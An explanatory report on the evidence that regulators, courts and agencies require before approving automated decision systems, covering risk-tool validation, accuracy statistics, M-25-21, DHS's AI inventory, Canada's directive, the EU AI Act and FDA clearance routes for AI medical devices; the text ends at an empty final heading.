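# What evidence institutions required before approving automated systems for consequential decisions

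## What approval means and what kinds of evidence exist

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. Courts, welfare agencies, border authorities, financial firms and hospitals use such systems for consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially affect someone's liberty, income, health, legal status or property. Approval is permission to start using a system. It can be a regulator's clearance, a court's adoption of a tool, an agency's internal sign-off or a firm's certification of its own product.

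Institutions in different fields have required very different evidence before letting software make decisions about people. The question of what evidence to require matters again now that regulators have begun, in 2025 and 2026, to approve AI agents for narrow tasks. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and acting on what it finds.

The same question applies to software that only advises. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a US workshop on government automation, describes a loan officer who may approve only applicants with a credit score above 580. When an applicant scores 580, the officer has to refuse the loan, so the score determines the outcome even though a human signs the refusal.

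### The five fields

Trading firms largely approve their own algorithms. In Britain they assess themselves against the technical standards in RTS 6, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reads some of the assessments afterwards. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms. Errors quickly cost money. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty orders in 2012, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013).

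Pretrial release is the decision whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges make it, often after seeing a risk score. *Many states require or recommend the use of a pretrial RAT* (risk assessment tool), an advocacy page, records that a state legislature, a court or a county administration may have introduced the score. An error jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or frees someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

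Agencies that pay benefits usually approve their own automated systems, within the powers the legislature has given them. A mistake can cut off a household's income or bill people for debts they do not owe. Border and immigration authorities also tend to approve their own screening tools. Wrongly flagging someone can lead to a refused visa or hours of questioning, while failing to flag someone can admit a person the law bars from entry.

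Medicine, where an error may mean a missed tumour or a wrong dose, has the most formal procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices after their makers show substantial equivalence, which means that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Landau and colleagues list five ways software can be wrong about a person: bad training data, a program that misstates the law, wrong or incomplete data about the individual, a human who misreads an unclear recommendation, and the statistical error that remains in a probabilistic tool even when no one makes a mistake. Evidence that rules out one of these problems may not help an approver assess the others.

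Legal authority comes first, because accuracy cannot make up for its absence. The evidence is mostly documents linking each rule in the program to the legal provision that permits it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, advises tagging every rule with the section of the Act it came from, and taking independent legal advice before automating any decision that involves discretion. These links show that the agency may do what it plans to do, but not that the programmers coded the rules correctly. The Ombudsman adds that publishing the rules does not show this either.

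Software testing checks the code. Testers enter cases with known right answers and compare the output or, in trading, run the algorithm in a simulated market that includes periods of stress. The Ombudsman wants agencies to start testing from the first level of legislative rules and to test again after every modification. A program can pass these tests and still correctly apply an unlawful rule or correctly compute a worthless score.

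For a system that predicts something, the usual next step is retrospective validation, which means running it on past cases whose outcomes are known. This is quick, cheap and harms no one, and it is the most common evidence in medicine. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices and found that 305 stated the timing of data collection. Of those, 252 relied on retrospective data alone.

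The weakness of this evidence is that the records are incomplete and measure outcomes imperfectly. A court learns whether a defendant would have offended on release only if a judge released that defendant, and it records arrests, which are an imperfect stand-in for offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) notes both problems. Records used to test a fraud detector are also incomplete if investigators examined only some of the past claims. Results from one setting may also not hold in another. Even Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt these tools, reports in its *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) that performance can vary widely with the setting and that researchers urge local validation before use.

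A prospective test tries the system on new cases in the place where it will run, following a plan fixed in advance. Ideally the plan includes an acceptance threshold, a level of performance below which the system fails. Landau and colleagues call for pilots on real data before any field deployment, and add that nobody in the test should end up worse off than under the old system. Trading firms do something similar when they send a few small orders to the live market and watch them closely. This kind of test can expose problems that a file of old cases would not show, such as a stale data feed or staff who misread the screen. It establishes accuracy only at that site over those weeks.

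Good average accuracy can conceal poor accuracy for some groups, so an evaluator can split the results by race, sex, age or nationality and compare error rates. Few evaluators publish this comparison. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products, of which 77 reported both the size of the subgroups and the results for them. A comparison can reveal a gap but cannot by itself identify the cause. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, recalls Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 proof that when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a tool cannot in general give both groups equally reliable flags and equal error rates. An approver who asks for "equal accuracy" therefore has to specify whether that means equally reliable flags or equal error rates.

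Outcome evidence shows whether people fare better when the system is in use, whereas the evidence discussed so far concerns the system's legality or its output. The strongest design is a randomised trial. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) analyses one in which chance determined whether a judge received the score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. Accuracy is a poor substitute for outcome evidence because a human often decides how to use the score. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* cites simulations in which risk tools may predict better than judges, but it also cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, where adopting a tool changed neither the incarceration rate nor the crime rate. Nobody knows how closely those judges followed the recommendations. Randomised trials are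 slow and expensive, and their results hold only for the version of the system and the courts tested.

Monitoring after release draws on complaints, appeals, incident reports and recalls. It covers the whole population over years, so it can detect slow changes and rare failures that a pilot would miss. But it detects harm only after it has happened, and it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported adverse events, including one death, involving just 36 of the 691 devices. The other 655 may have had no problems, or their problems may not have been reported. A person wrongly refused by a benefits system may never learn that software played a part.

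### Measures of accuracy

Approvers usually receive evidence about predictions as a few statistics that are easy to confuse. For a tool that flags some cases and passes the rest, sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it passes, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone the tool examines. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which is what an official reviewing a flagged case needs to know.

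In an invented example, an agency runs a fraud detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The detector correctly flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged claims are fraudulent, so the positive predictive value is about 8%, and eleven of every twelve flagged claims are honest.

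The detector has not malfunctioned. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small rate of error among them swamps the true finds. Overall accuracy would not have warned anyone, since the detector is right about 90% of claims, and a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*:

positive predictive value = *s* × *b* ÷ [*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)]

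Holding sensitivity and specificity at 90% and changing only the base rate gives the following results for 10,000 claims.

| Base rate | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

Pollanen rearranges the formula to find how good a tool would have to be. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the invented detector, this is 90% over 10%, or 9. At a 1% base rate, flags are right half the time only if the ratio reaches 99. If sensitivity stays at 90%, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%.

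Validation studies often report none of this and give the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient because it does not depend on the cut-off for a flag. But it also does not depend on the base rate, so it is a bad guide to the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. By Pollanen's approximate figures, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a positive predictive value of about 70% when half the people have the outcome, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do.

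Each of these numbers is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far it could be off by chance. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. If testers had measured the detector's 90% sensitivity on 100 fraudulent claims, the interval would run from roughly 83% to 94%. On ten fraudulent claims it would run from about 60% to 98%, and at a 1% base rate a random test file of 1,000 claims contains only about ten. Even 300 cases with no serious failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. Lin and colleagues report that 300 was the median sample size in the FDA summaries that gave one.

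### Evidence demanded, supplied and published

"There was no trial" can mean that the rules required none, that the developer ran none, or that nobody published the results. Critics of approvals often confuse these meanings.

Official advice about evidence is easily mistaken for a legal requirement. Nearly all AI devices in the United States come through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is based on substantial equivalence and, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, does not require prospective human testing. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) stated at the outset that it was not binding. It set out three questions for makers: whether the output has an accepted link to the medical condition, whether the software processes its data correctly, and whether using the output achieves its purpose in the intended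 patients. The FDA withdrew this guidance on 7 January 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. The Ombudsman's checklist for Australian agencies is also optional.

Developers and users sometimes supply less evidence than institutions require. In 2018 California's legislature passed SB 10, which would have required counties to use a "validated" pretrial tool. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) reports that 42 of the 46 counties with pretrial services were using some tool by 2015, but that the state's Judicial Council worried that only the PSA met the bill's validation requirements. Voters rejected the law in 2020, so it never took effect. In British trading, the FCA found that some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6 and that some firms tested their algorithms without formal written procedures.

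Evidence given to a regulator may not be published. Lin and colleagues found that 46.7% of the public FDA summaries they read gave no study design, 95.5% gave no demographic information and 91.3% gave no assessment of bias, but the makers may have given the agency more. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the devices to registered trials (four of them retrospective, by their own table), 12 to posted results and three to trials of patient outcomes such as death or serious illness. They searched FDA summary pages and a database of medical papers, so they would have missed any study that a maker kept private, and "actually tested" in the title goes beyond what their method can show. They acknowledge that missing publications do not necessarily indicate deficient oversight. Their stronger point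 is that doctors and patients cannot check a device's benefit without seeing the evidence.

Some legislatures require publication. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a provision of California's Penal Code that requires regular validation of pretrial tools and public disclosure. Elsewhere, even a lawsuit may not end secrecy. In a 2021 New York case described in the same paper, an expert witness could examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, only under strict confidentiality terms set by its owner.

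## Finding out who must approve a system and what they may demand

An approver can require evidence only if the rules let them ask for it and reject a system that lacks it. Who holds that power varies between fields, and for some systems nobody does. Five arrangements are common.

An outside regulator examines a medical device before the maker may sell it. The maker produces the evidence, and the regulator can reject the device only on grounds the law allows, such as a lack of substantial equivalence to an older device.

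In other cases, the owner certifies its own system, as British trading firms do. The people who write the evidence and the people who read it then work for the same company, which wants to use the system.

Courts and legislatures sometimes decide by rule whether to adopt a tool. They can reject it or set a standard for it, as California's legislature did when it wrote the word "validated" into SB 10. A judge who later sees a defendant's score can often disregard it, but usually had no part in choosing the tool and may never see the evidence behind it.

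Benefits and border agencies mostly approve their own systems. Many buy them from a vendor, so the contract is their best chance to demand evidence. In its April 2025 memo M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, encourages them, where practicable, to record a purchased system's known limits and the origin of its training data, to test it in real-world conditions, and to make sure the vendor has not trained it on the test data. If an agency signs without such terms, the vendor may have little reason to cooperate afterwards.

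An exemption can mean that nobody has to examine the system. M-25-21 does not count software as AI if it follows only rules that people wrote. A benefits calculator built this way falls outside the memo even if it misstates the law and affects many people. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the memo's safeguards whatever software they use.

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who reads it | Can they refuse? | Does the public see it? |
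|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside body examines the product before sale | The maker | A regulator or an authorised inspection body | Yes, on grounds set by law | Usually a summary at most |
| Owner certifies itself | The owner | The owner's managers, and perhaps a regulator later | The managers can; a regulator usually acts only after release | Rarely |
| Court or legislature adopts a tool by rule | The developer or outside researchers | Legislators, senior judges and their advisers | Yes, at the time of adoption | The rule is public, but the data and code may not be |
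| Agency signs off internally or through procurement | The vendor and the agency's project staff | An agency official, sometimes with an internal reviewer | Yes, but the official works for the agency that wants the system | Only where a rule requires publication |
| Exemption | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | No one has to be asked | At most a notice that the system exists |

One system can be subject to two sets of rules. A federal hospital that buys an FDA-cleared device must still follow M-25-21 when deciding whether to use it. Canada, the United States and the European Union have each written rules that apply across several fields, mainly to cover systems that no outside body examines.

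### Canada's directive

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It covers AI and other automated systems used in administrative decisions, including simple rule-based programs, which are not covered in the United States.

A department planning a system first answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a percentage score that places the project at one of four impact levels, from level I for minor and easily reversed effects to level IV for grave and permanent ones. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Adopting them does not lower the level. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, only a new assessment with updated information about the project can.

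A project at level II or above also needs peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says the department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the final results of the impact assessment before production too. The department must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

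The questionnaire is the weak point because the department answers it about its own project, and an optimistic answer can lower the score and so remove safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed other challenges, including the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication.

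### The US memo M-25-21

M-25-21 defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use meet this definition when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. They include pretrial risk scores, face recognition by law enforcement, risk assessments of visa applicants, detection of benefit fraud and medical diagnosis. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, who can reverse the finding at any time.

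Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor will not reveal the code or the model, the agency can query the system and study its answers. It can also give the vendor test data and get back the results, but then it must trust the vendor to run the test properly.

The agency must also write an impact assessment. This document has to cover:

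- the system's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process;
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- costs, and a schedule for reassessment;
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

After release, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and collect feedback. It must also provide a fail-safe where practicable and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal.

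These requirements set no acceptance threshold, so an agency could record a high error rate and still go ahead. The internal reviewer can criticise the assessment but cannot block the system, because the official who accepts the risk only has to receive the comments. OMB also dropped its 2024 memo's explicit requirement to assess differences in performance between demographic groups (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026).

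An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives the unmet requirement. The officer can do so for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as the law allows.

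Agencies can also avoid the safeguards in ways that take less work. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still let people opt out where possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. The safeguards also do not apply if an official determines that a listed use is not high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of that decision too, but it does not have to show that the safeguards would have done harm.

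The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the main US immigration agencies, has since given itself a broader waiver power. An internal directive that took effect in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive anything in the directive, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. But waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply to high-impact systems. It is less clear that those rules would apply to a waiver of the department's own prohibitions, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

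### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most obligations on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and several kinds of risk assessment in policing and migration.

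For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. It examines its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to read the documentation before the sale, although national authorities can demand it later. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider that has not fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to inspect products. If a medical device already needs such an inspection, the inspection also covers its AI. Providers register systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public part of the database.

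The high-risk obligations are not yet in force. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley describes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and support in place first. The standards matter a great deal to a provider that assesses itself, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and without a standard the provider has to decide what that means.

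### What US agencies have done

US agencies were slow to comply even before M-25-21. OMB's 2024 memo required them to publish compliance plans by September of that year, but *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) found that only about half did so on time.

The most detailed evidence about the newer memo comes from DHS's public inventory of its AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted the active uses in the version DHS posted in January 2026. DHS classed 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". It therefore ruled out nearly half of the 97 uses that it accepted as high-impact or had to presume were high-impact.

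For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI only supported a decision. One of these is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that immigration officers can find people. DHS maintains that an address is not a principal basis for any action. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy to treat a tool as lower-risk because a human reviews its output. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which partly supports her view. But under the same memo, AI can also contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. Whether that is true of ELITE depends on how much officers rely on the addresses, which can't be determined from a description of the software.

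Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. However, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field. An officer captures an image of a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends it to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the app on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21.

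ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 classed the app as both deployed and high-impact. The app had been in use for eight months by then, but ICE still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process as "in-progress". It had not yet identified the potential impacts, because it planned to do so during the assessment. It also said it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, since CBP owns and operates them.

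It is debatable whether this broke OMB's rules. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys any high-impact system, but it gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had the safeguards in place, so in January ICE could still argue that it had time. On either reading, officers were using the app on people before ICE had finished the tests that were supposed to come first.

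Privacy campaigners had already complained in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although a preliminary government analysis indicated that one was required. Older assessments may cover some of the databases behind the app.

DHS did not post a revised inventory until July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the safeguard sections for its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The new entry for Mobile Fortify reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but EconoTimes notes that DHS gave no monitoring results or performance rate. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened between April and July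 with systems whose safeguards had been missing from the inventory. DHS may have finished the work by the deadline and published it late, or it may have kept using systems it should have switched off.

Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reports on a DHS document with plans to give local police face recognition that federal immigration agents use. Under M-25-21, a significant change in a system's context or scope of use can count as a significant modification, and an agency's impact assessment must include procedures for reassessing the system after such a modification.

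### Reclassified and missing systems

DHS also used the easier ways out of the requirements for other systems in its July revision. FedScoop found that ICE had moved its licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in-progress". CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already entered. DHS did explain why it had downgraded a visa database, describing the database as an advanced search function. It also reclassified one system, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, as high-impact, but declared that an appeal process was not applicable.

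Inventories can also misreport or omit AI uses. The same revision showed that ICE had been using a translation tool since June 2025, though the January version listed it as not yet deployed. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses that DHS had recorded internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification. Outside DHS, the FBI had nine high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, including face recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

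### Paperwork or a record to challenge

Critics can cite all this as evidence that impact assessments become paperwork, since an agency can answer every question without showing that its system works. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS's inventory contained the required information. That finding concerned the completeness of the entries, and Mobile Fortify's safeguards were still unfinished at the time. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. DHS also has an incentive to rate systems as less risky because, as Bowman told FedScoop, "the file gets thinner" as soon as the department decides that a system carries less risk than it first thought.

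Even a poor record gives outsiders something to challenge. ICE had to disclose that Mobile Fortify had no finished appeal process, which is how reporters knew. Because the January version was still available, they could also see that CBP had deleted its safeguard information. A signed risk acceptance also gives an inspector or a court a particular official to question. Bowman himself praised the translation tool's entry, which named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

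Public exposure of Mobile Fortify's unfinished tests has not so far stopped ICE from using the app, which DHS still listed as deployed in its revised inventory. Part of the trouble is that the public learned of the unfinished tests after eight months of use. Canada requires publication before a system goes into production, when an objection can still prevent harm. M-25-21 also does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments or test results, only an inventory and summaries of their waivers and determinations. A lawyer whose client was misidentified could learn from the inventory that ICE has monitoring protocols, but not how often the app returns the wrong person.

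## Clearing medical software by comparison with an earlier product

A company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells medical software in the United States, whereas ICE needed no outside body's permission to use Mobile Fortify. The evidence the FDA can demand depends on which of three legal routes the product takes.

### The three routes

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III includes devices about which too little is known to write controls that would make them reasonably safe and effective. An FDA order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), explains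 that a device introduced since 28 May 1976 falls into class III automatically and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device that does not need premarket approval.

Premarket approval is the route for class III devices. The maker has to show with clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, describe in detail how and where it is made, and report to the FDA every year after approval. The FDA often inspects the factory before approving the device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024 and found that only two had gone through premarket approval.

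The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The maker must persuade the FDA that general and special controls are enough to keep the device reasonably safe and effective. If the maker succeeds, the FDA creates a new device type and writes the controls for it, which can be based on data from that one product. Twenty-two of the 903 devices took this route.

Another 877, or 97%, took the 510(k) route. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. This is often much less work than proving from scratch that a device helps patients.

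A cleared device can become the predicate for the next one. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one generation of products to another. Windecker and colleagues point out that a maker may even choose a predicate whose own manufacturer has voluntarily recalled it. How much this matters depends on the special controls, because they apply to every later product of the same type.

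### Controls that bind later products

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the back of the eye and reports whether a patient has more than mild damage. In April 2018 the FDA granted its maker's De Novo request, after a trial with 900 patients in primary care. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consulting firm's copy of the decision, includes the special controls for what the FDA now calls retinal diagnostic software devices. The maker of any such device has to provide:

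- clinical data on sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who really are free of the disease), each with a confidence interval;
- tests under the conditions in which people will use the device;
- measurements of how far the results vary with the operator and the camera;
- a training programme for operators, and a test of its effect on their performance;
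- a protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- labelling that summarises the clinical results and describes the patients and clinics in the study.

These controls set no minimum accuracy. The IDx-DR trial had used goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but the FDA did not include them in the regulation.

AEYE Health won clearance for a rival product, AEYE-DS, in November 2022, with IDx-DR as the predicate. The retinal controls required clinical data. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the company enrolled 531 people with diabetes at seven American sites and one in Israel. Operators who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre graded those images to establish the correct answers.

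AEYE-DS found 53 of the 57 patients with more than mild damage whose results the company could fully analyse, a sensitivity of 93%. It correctly ruled out such damage in 370 of the 405 patients without it, a specificity of 91%. The company had set goals of 82% and 87% in advance, and the lower end of each confidence interval, not just the estimate, had to exceed its goal. The lower ends were 83.3% and 88.2%.

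If AEYE-DS had missed one more of the 57 patients with the disease, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity would have fallen to about 81% and the study would have failed. Most people who come for screening don't have the disease, so even this study measured sensitivity on only those 57. The results also cover only 462 of the 531 participants.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the phrase "substantially equivalent" suggests. AEYE Health tested its own software on new patients, with the kind of operators who would later use it, against goals set beforehand. It had to produce clinical data because of what the FDA wrote in 2018 about another company's product.

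### Updates to IDx-DR

FDA's *TPLC*, a database that follows products after they reach the market, lists five later clearances for this device type. Two went to Digital Diagnostics, the renamed maker of IDx-DR, for new versions of that product.

The first update, cleared in June 2021, mostly changed what the operator sees. Digital Diagnostics added step-by-step on-screen instructions, feedback on image quality during the examination, a training mode and a dark display. According to the FDA's summary, on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page for this version, the agency did not base its finding of equivalence on clinical performance data. The company instead supplied software tests and a usability test, in which people who had never used the program took four good enough photographs in a simulated clinic. For clinical evidence, the summary refers to the original trial.

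This seems reasonable for a dark display. It is a little harder to judge for changes that affect how operators take the photographs, since the software's answer depends on those photographs. The usability test covered taking the photographs but did not check the resulting diagnoses.

In the second update, cleared in June 2022, Digital Diagnostics replaced the part of the analysis software that decides whether a photograph is good enough to use. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company ran the new version on images from 850 participants in the original trial and compared the results with those of the old version.

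| Result on the same 850 people | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People for whom the software gave a result | 819 (96.4%) | 809 (95.2%) |
| Diseased patients found, among those given a result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Healthy patients passed, among those given a result | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity if every missing result counts as an error | 85.2% | 84.2% |

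Sensitivity appears to rise slightly in the second row, although the new version found two fewer diseased patients, because it gave no result for more people and the calculation leaves them out. If every missing result counts as an error, sensitivity falls by a percentage point. That is a worst case, because the warnings for IDx-DR tell clinics to retest or refer any patient who gets no result. The differences are small on either calculation, and the FDA's summary reports both.

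Reusing the images was quick and allowed a direct comparison on the same people, but it could not reproduce a live examination. In a clinic, the new software would decide when an operator has to take another photograph, whereas the operators in the original trial had responded to the old software.

### Devices tested on stored scans

Many makers of imaging software can get clearance without taking new images. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the orthopaedic AI devices it examined had a retrospective clinical analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% had no reported clinical testing. Makers in the last group relied on technical or clinical similarity to the predicate. Seven devices went through the "special" 510(k), a faster version of the route. Four of them had no reported clinical testing, and the other three were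 tested on stored images.

Stored scans can fairly test whether software recognises a fracture, but they are less informative about a triage tool, which moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. A maker can use stored scans to measure how many urgent cases the tool flags, but not to find out whether a radiologist reads them sooner or whether false alarms delay other patients. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* counted 69 AI devices for detection, diagnosis or triage in June 2022, of which 65 had come through 510(k) and four through De Novo.

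### What the audits counted

Four audits have tried to measure the evidence behind AI devices as a whole. They counted different things, although they are often quoted together.

| Devices | Data up to | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691 | July 2023 | Study details in the FDA's public summaries | 53 devices with prospective data, 6 with randomised trials, 3 with patient outcomes |
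| 903 | August 2024 | Any clinical performance study in those summaries | 505 reported one, 218 stated that there was none, 180 did not say |
| 950 | November 2024 | Recalls, and whether the summary reported clinical validation | 60 devices recalled, in 182 recall events |
| 1,357 | December 2025 | Registered trials linked to the devices, and published results | 34 devices with registered trials, 3 with patient outcomes |

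All four teams worked from the FDA's list of AI devices, so the audits overlap heavily and do not provide four independent confirmations.

The figures for 903 devices are the most useful for distinguishing studies that were never done from studies that were done but not published. For 218 devices (24%), the summary states that no clinical performance study was done. The summaries for another 180 do not mention a study, so either explanation is possible. The other 505 devices had a study, but Windecker and colleagues could not find the design of 259. The remaining studies were 193 retrospective studies, 41 prospective studies without randomisation and 12 randomised trials.

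That makes 53 prospective studies among 903 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined a list one and a half times as long but found only 34 devices with registered trials, probably because they looked for trial registration numbers and so would have missed a study that a summary described without giving its number. Their count is a better measure of how easily an outsider can trace a trial than of how many trials took place.

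Only three of the 34 trials had a patient outcome as their main result. In 28, the main result was accuracy or another stand-in for a health outcome, and in the other three it was a measure of process, such as workflow efficiency. This finding is harder to explain away because outcome trials missing from the count are probably rare. A company that had shown its software saved lives would have good commercial reasons to publish the result. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of those with registered trials.

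### Recalls and missing evidence

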